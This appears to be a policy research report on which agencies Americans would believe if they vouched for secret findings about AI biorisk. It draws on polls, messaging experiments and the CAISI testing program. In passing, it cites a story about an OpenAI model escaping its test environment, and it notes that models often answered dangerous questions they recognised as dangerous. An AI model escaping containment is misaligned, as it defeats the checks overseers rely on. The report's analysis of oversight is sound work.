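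People were 9 points more likely to choose a vaccine that the CDC recommended than one that President Trump recommended. The World Health Organization's advantage over Trump was 6 points, while Joe Biden's was 2 points and could have been chance. The CDC and WHO advantages were about as large as the effect of raising a vaccine's effectiveness from 50% to 70%, which made people 7 points more likely to choose it.

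Every hypothetical vaccine had an endorser, so the experiment cannot show whether the CDC's endorsement made people more willing to be vaccinated or Trump's made them less willing. Kreps and colleagues did not report the endorsements' effects separately for Republicans and Democrats. When the experiment was run, a majority of Republicans still trusted the CDC, so a CDC endorsement might have a much smaller effect now.

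The experiment included no security agency and did not describe vaccination as national defense. The closest thing to a security cue was the vaccine's country of origin. People were 13 points less likely to choose a Chinese vaccine than an American one, a larger effect than any endorsement had, but only 4 points less likely to choose a British one. The gap for the Chinese vaccine may partly reflect doubts about quality and partly suspicion of a rival.

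### Messages about AI risk

Studies of AI messages have mostly measured which dangers worry people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reported a test with 1,063 respondents in which warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people and warnings about human extinction performed worst in every demographic group. A biorisk finding falls between these, since a virus is easier to picture than extinction by AI but further from daily life than a lost job.

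In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who gave moment-by-moment reactions to messages about AI risk. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that begins with present problems such as jobs and privacy, moves on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and ends with catastrophes that people might cause. Engagious reports that this story worked for both sexes and both ideologies. But focus groups are small and these had no control group, so the finding is better treated as drafting advice than as an estimate of an effect.

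Studies that touch on the messenger have other limits:

- *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner or a news article from *Wired*. The author and the argument changed together, so the study cannot show which one mattered.
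- Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested quotations from prominent people after removing the speakers' names. That isolates the message but leaves out the messenger.
- A 2025 survey experiment on a large American sample randomly varied both the content and the source of messages about AI, but the subject was AI's effect on the environment.

A national-security frame could also present an AI model either as a possible weapon, which argues for caution, or as an advantage over China, which argues for speed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most voters in an April survey preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. The survey measured policy preferences rather than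 beliefs. An official who mentions "national security" without saying which meaning is intended may still leave some listeners thinking mainly about the race with China.

### How far the results apply to AI biorisk

Most of these experiments used a subject on which the parties had long disagreed, but at least for now, Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to consider AI risky. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 people, 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats considered it at least somewhat risky for society (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026).

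For *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders (2016) ran nine survey experiments on international issues, from the rise of China to climate change. On some issues, messages from any expert could shift opinion, even an unnamed expert or one from the other party. On the most divided issues, only messages attributed to a political party did.

A warning about AI biorisk might therefore persuade people no matter who delivers it, provided that party leaders have not taken sides. If a president disputed the warning, the climate experiments would be a better guide, and Republican politicians might matter more than any agency. Bolsen and colleagues found the largest effect on Republicans when Republican leaders described climate change as a security threat, which lowered suspicion that politics drives climate research by nearly a full point on a seven-point scale.

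The experiments also predate a sharp fall in trust in the military. The share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence in it has roughly halved since Bolsen and colleagues ran their experiment, and Republicans' confidence has also fallen. The increases that military leaders produced among Democrats in 2018 may since have disappeared or even reversed. The experiment's wording may also be less effective with Democrats now, because it described the military leaders as "including generals and homeland security officers", and few Democrats now trust the Department of Homeland Security.

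Surprise probably helped the military speakers on climate change. Both Bolsen and colleagues and Motta and colleagues suggest that a message carries more weight when the audience does not expect it from the speaker. People expect a general to worry about biological weapons, so a general's warning about them would lack this advantage. The military's greater expertise on weapons may make up for some of the difference, but it is hard to guess how much.

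The most important difference is secrecy, because none of these experiments told people that evidence existed but that they could not see it. A reader who doubted the soldier's article could look up the evidence on climate change, and the descriptions of the hypothetical vaccines included figures for effectiveness and side effects. Secrecy might make people rely more on the messenger, since they have no other basis for judging the claim, or it might make them dismiss the claim whoever delivers it.

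### An experiment that would answer the question

The experiment would cross two messengers with two ways of framing the harm, keep the rest of the text the same, and analyze responses by party. All participants would read that a federal agency had tested a new AI model and concluded that it could substantially help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, and that the test results must stay secret.

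| | Security frame | Health frame |
|---|---|---|
| **Defense Department official** | A hostile group could use the virus as a weapon | The virus could start a deadly outbreak |
| **CDC official** | A hostile group could use the virus as a weapon | The virus could start a deadly outbreak |

The two officials should have matching roles, for example a career scientist at each agency. Otherwise the experiment would partly compare a soldier with a doctor, or a political appointee with a staff member. The main question should be whether participants think the finding is probably true, because people can believe a warning and still oppose restricting the model. Researchers should ask about trust in the two agencies at least a week earlier, so that participants are not prompted to think about trust as they read. Since the finding would be invented, researchers would have to tell participants so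 at the end.

Most of the cost comes from the sample size. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups at the usual 5% significance level requires about 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² people in each group, where *p* is the share who believe the claim. With *p* at one half, which requires the largest sample, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,570 people in each group. That would be enough to learn whether the public as a whole believes the Defense Department more than the CDC.

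Testing whether the messenger's effect differs between Republicans and Democrats takes far more people. The effect has to be estimated separately in each party, and both estimates are uncertain, so the comparison has twice the variance and needs twice as many people in each group. Detecting a 5-point difference in the effect takes about 3,140 people in each of four cells, one for each pairing of party (Republican or Democrat) and messenger (Defense Department or CDC). That is about 12,560 people, or nearly 16,000 adults if the sample has to include enough Republicans and also covers people who lean to neither party. Golby and colleagues collected nearly 12,000 interviews for their experiments, so the number is large but not unrealistic.

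Half of each cell would read each frame, so the same participants could show whether the security frame affects the parties differently, again to within about 5 points. Any advantage a messenger gains from a matching frame is harder to detect. Within one party, the experiment would reliably find it only if it were about 7 points or more.

A smaller study would still be worth running first. In YouGov's February 2026 poll, Republicans trusted the Defense Department more than the CDC by 29 points, and Democrats trusted the CDC more by 35. If those gaps carried over fully into belief in the agencies' findings, the messenger's effect would differ between the parties by 64 points. If only a sixth carried over, the difference would be about 10 points, which a study of about 3,140 Republicans and Democrats in total could detect. If a study of that size found no such difference, the choice between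 these two agencies would probably matter much less than expected from the polls.

A control group that reads the claim with no named agency would show whether either messenger raises belief or one just lowers it less than the other. A follow-up a week later would also be useful, because the effect of correcting the health care rumor had faded by then. Researchers could repeat the experiment after the next change of president, when each party's trust in the two agencies may have changed again.

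## Who vouches for AI biorisk findings now, and who believes them

No federal agency regularly tells Americans what its tests of AI biorisk have found. A civilian center in the Commerce Department leads much of the government's testing and works mainly with security agencies. Its most detailed recent statement on biology is about how readily a Chinese model answers sensitive questions. Americans tell pollsters they would rather have independent experts test AI models than leave it to the government or the companies, and most Republican voters want the law to require independent testing.

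### The testing center and its partners

The Biden administration founded the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would pay more attention to commercial AI's potential while still evaluating safety. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

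The latest name comes from President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "super intelligence", or "SI". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin correcting a reporter who said "AI" during a briefing on a nationwide halt to flights.

Britain also dropped the word "safety" when its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, not subjects such as bias. The institute works with the defense ministry's science laboratory but belongs to the science ministry, much as the American center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute and the American center both still test whether models could help someone make a biological weapon.

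NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the center to lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks, including biosecurity. It lists the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies as partners. The Energy Department contributes the national laboratories, which have both weapons experts and biologists.

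No health agency is on that list, which is not exhaustive. When the institute set up a task force on national-security testing in November 2024, its members included the NIH and the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. It is unclear whether the NIH still takes part. The CDC has no announced role in testing AI models.

The health agencies' main defenses apply after a chatbot has given advice. HHS publishes guidance on how companies that make synthetic DNA should check their customers and orders, and the CDC helps regulate laboratories that hold dangerous agents. Through this work, the agencies learn which steps a would-be attacker finds hard, which a tester would want to know.

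CAISI announced May 2026 agreements with three developers that cover tests before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change for a White House that had prized rapid innovation. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that a White House official gave no immediate details of how the government would report results from its wider program of hacking tests. There does not seem to be any published rule on when biology results should reach the public.

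### What they have said about biology

The American and British institutes published joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, and both tests included biology. NIST's list of the center's announcements since then includes 2026 assessments of four Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but no comparable assessment of an American model from 2025 or 2026.

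CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of the findings the center publishes. It found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. The center wrote the questions and keeps them private. It says the test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions could score as badly as one that gave correct ones.

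In the same assessment, GLM-5.2 got 91% on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, within about five points of the American models. Its scientific knowledge and lower refusal rate are worrying, but neither test measures how much it would help a novice make a weapon. The center also notes that anyone who runs the model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

This is attestation on a small scale, because the public has to take the center's word for what a private test contained. The finding also suits the center's mission, which NIST says includes assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure American dominance of international standards. The center would therefore be more persuasive if it criticized an American model.

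The center has said less about Chinese models' biology skills than about their hacking skills. For example, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not cover biology.

The center's partnership with Scale AI began with chemistry, at the government's request. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which averaged about 50% correct, and the best scored about 67%. Models often answered even when they recognized that a question could be dangerous. Scale keeps the data private so that developers can't train their models on the answers, a good reason for secrecy that has nothing to do with weapons.

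On November 24, 2026, the center published draft guidance on measuring uplift, the extra help that a model gives a user. The draft shows that the center still publishes some work, although the Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing research. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 22, 2027, so an agency vouching for an uplift result this winter would do so before the government had settled on how to measure uplift.

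The British institute has been more forthcoming, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes its tests for a general audience. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports one of the results, that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a difficult virology task with AI as with the internet alone. The institute published the size of the effect but left out details that would help an attacker. Having "security" in its name evidently didn't prevent this, so the American center's silence about American models is probably a policy choice rather than a consequence of working on security.

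### Whom Americans want to test AI

Polls on who should test AI rarely name an agency. The oldest useful one is from 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how much confidence they had in various bodies to develop AI. University researchers (50%) and the military (49%) ranked highest. The poll predates ChatGPT and the recent fall in Democrats' confidence in the military, so it is weak evidence of current opinion.

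*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technology and national security. Asked who should run safety tests, with more than one answer allowed, 72% of respondents chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. The report does not break these answers down by party. In the same survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said the government should keep safety and data-security rules even if AI develops more slowly.

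Other polls agree about independence:

- Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults on June 18–19, found that 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) says that support for regulation in the poll was overwhelming whatever people's politics.
- ARI (2026), short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI rules, commissioned a May survey of 750 Republican voters. Of these, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing for the most advanced systems, and 17% preferred voluntary tests by the companies.
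- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found 86% support for independent safety standards.

People are much less sure who these independent experts should be, or who should be in charge. In a December 2025 Fox News poll (Balara, 2025), eight in ten voters favored a careful approach to AI, but they agreed little about who should regulate it. Support for "independent experts" may be high partly because respondents can imagine experts they like, which they can't do with a named agency like the FBI.

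While Anthropic and the government were arguing over whether a new model was safe, Verasight asked people which of the two they trusted more to decide. Of those polled, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough about the dispute to have an opinion. On such disputes in general, 49% thought the government should have the final say and 16% thought the companies should. A government attester would therefore start with an advantage over the developer, but most people would have no opinion until they heard one from someone else.

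Anthropic now regularly surveys the general public. According to Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*, 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI, and 43% trust independent experts. In the same survey, 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans want the government to have a role in regulating AI. Anthropic has little to gain from reporting that people distrust AI companies, which makes the 15% easier to believe.

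Democrats want AI regulation but lack confidence in the people who would now do it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), which surveyed people on February 17–23, found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively. The change is another example of the president-in-power effect, on a subject where the parties mostly want the same thing.

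The most detailed figures by party are about the president. *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on September 15–16, with a margin of error of 4 points. The Economist and YouGov asked registered voters about their confidence in Trump's handling of AI the same week, so the question is evidently becoming standard.

| Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
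| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 19% | 4% | 40% | 15% |
| Disapprove of it | 52% | 86% | 18% | 50% |
| Not sure | 29% | 10% | 42% | 36% |
| Think Trump puts innovation first | 55% | 63% | 42% | 60% |
| Think Trump puts safety first | 13% | 3% | 28% | 9% |
| Put safety first themselves | 76% | 80% | 73% | 77% |

Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president but 40% approved of his handling of AI policy. Most of the difference came from people who weren't sure about his AI policy. Republican voters don't seem to have settled on a party position on AI, so an agency's statement could influence them more now than after they do.

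### The NSA and the cryptographic weaknesses

A security agency is already involved in a dispute over AI findings that the public cannot see. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The NSA also wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with the agency, according to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026).

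Anthropic and OpenAI said on December 5, 2026, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that the weaknesses they had found and reported to the government posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

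Here the developers reassured the public, who learned of the agency's request from a newspaper. The NSA also has conflicting interests when it judges what should stay secret. It protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so a weakness in a widely used code is both a danger and an opportunity for it. The agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for years, until hackers leaked the tool it had built to exploit the flaw and others used that tool in the 2017 WannaCry attack. People who remember that may well wonder whether the secrecy is meant to protect them or the agency.

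The comparison with biology is imperfect. A cryptographer can often prove that an attack works without revealing how, for example by solving a public challenge that should be impossible. A claim that a model helps novices make a virus can't be proved this way. Secrecy about a weak code can also end once engineers replace it, but a recipe for a dangerous virus may stay dangerous indefinitely. The case for withholding a biorisk finding is therefore stronger than for a cryptographic one, and the public may never get to check what an agency said about it.

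### Security agencies as attesters

Security agencies have the clearances, secure buildings and classified knowledge of weapons that some biological tests require, and Republicans trust them much more than they trust public health agencies.

But security agencies also buy AI. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A department that wants to use a model has a reason to play down the model's dangers, or to emphasize the dangers of letting others have it.

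The government can also get into disputes with the companies it would have to judge. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow it to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security, and Anthropic sued. If the department had announced during the dispute that a secret test showed Claude to be a biological danger, many people would have seen the announcement as revenge, however good the test. Because testing is voluntary, a developer in such a dispute could also refuse to let the government test its models.

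Outsiders have few ways to check a security agency. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost any information about its activities. Congressional committees and inspectors general can see more, but they usually report long afterward, as the Senate did on Russian interference.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly criticizes Executive Order 14409 because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. The paper proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standard. These centers have secure facilities and cannot take money from the developers. But they get much of their funding from the Defense Department, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting the Pentagon. A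 similar arrangement for biorisk would need laboratories with different expertise.

### Health agencies as attesters

The best argument for trusting the health agencies is that an AI biorisk finding is partly a claim about disease. The CDC and the NIH have people who have grown viruses and followed outbreaks, and who know how often a protocol that looks fine on paper fails in the lab. Someone has to judge whether a protocol would work in practice before calling a model dangerous. The health agencies also have less reason than the military to want a powerful model for themselves, although they are customers too, since HHS, their parent department, gave its staff ChatGPT in 2025.

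Their weakness is credibility with both parties. The NIH has a particular problem with this subject because it funded a nonprofit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory at the center of the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a lab. Most Republicans believe that theory, and they could see an NIH warning about engineered viruses as coming from people who had paid for risky virus research. A general survey question about the agency would not pick up that reaction.

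The health agencies would also need access to the secret evidence. Some HHS staff hold clearances, so the obstacle is organizational rather than legal.

### A standards body, or outside experts with clearances

The testing center avoids some of these problems. It doesn't arrest people or recommend vaccines, and most people have probably never heard of it. It already has agreements with the main American developers. Nobody seems to have published a poll of trust in NIST by party. The nearest measure is an AP-NORC poll, which found that 44% of adults had at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies generally.

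The center's obscurity protects it only until its first controversial finding. Its name now includes a term that the president is promoting, and its staff reportedly answer informally to a White House office, so a Democrat who looked it up might conclude that it belongs to Trump. After the next change of president, a Republican might find it under a fourth name, and each new name makes it harder for the center to build a recognizable track record.

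Outside experts with clearances would come closest to what people say they want. JASON, a panel of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government on classified questions since 1960. Its members have university careers to return to, so an administration has less power over them than over a staff scientist. But the government still decides what they study and whether anyone can read the results. A panel like this would be much more useful for AI biorisk if it could publish its conclusions, including any dissent, without the hiring agency's permission.

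### What each attester would probably change

The table uses YouGov's trust figures from February 2026 for a rough comparison of each party's average belief in a warning. It assumes that everyone first thinks the warning is 30% likely to be true, that people who trust the agency then accept it completely, and that nobody else changes their mind.

| Who vouches | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
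| Defense Department | 73% | 41% |
| NSA | 66% | 44% |
| CDC | 53% | 66% |
| NIH | 52% | 55% |
| Defense Department and CDC together | 73–97% | 66–77% |

The ranges in the last row depend on how many people trust both agencies. At the low end, everyone who trusts the less trusted agency also trusts the other one. The calculation assumes that the second agency's involvement puts nobody off.

Real changes in opinion would be much smaller, since endorsements moved opinion by less than ten points in the larger experiments on generals and vaccines. The order of the rows is more reliable than the sizes.

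A warning from the Defense Department would probably persuade more Republicans than one from any other agency, though their confidence in the military has fallen since February. If Trump dismissed the warning, many Republicans would probably follow him, but this is less certain because they are unsure about his AI policy.

A health agency alone would change few Republican minds, and the NIH might change even fewer than its overall trust figure suggests. Adding the CDC to a Defense Department warning would probably make little difference, and could do some harm if it reminded Republicans of the pandemic. A finding from the testing center would have a modest effect at first, because few Republicans know of it. But most Republican voters want independent tests, so the center might persuade them by explaining how it did the testing and who checked it.

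**Democrats.** A security agency's reassurance would probably do almost nothing to reassure Democrats while Trump is president. In the September poll, 63% of them thought he put innovation first in AI and 3% thought he put safety first, so they would expect his officials to call an American model safe. A warning about an American model would go against that expectation, so it might persuade more of them than you would expect from the Defense Department's 16% trust figure.

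Democrats would probably take a warning from the CDC more seriously than one from the Defense Department, especially if a career CDC scientist gave it. They would find a reassurance from Kennedy's department less convincing. A joint statement would persuade Democrats mainly because of the CDC's involvement, provided the CDC had examined the evidence itself.

The testing center's effect on Democrats is the hardest to predict. The party's voters want oversight of AI but doubt that this government can provide it, and the center's new name is unlikely to help. Publishing an unfavorable finding about an American company, with the method and the reviewers' names, would probably earn the center more credibility with them than any number of reports on Chinese models.
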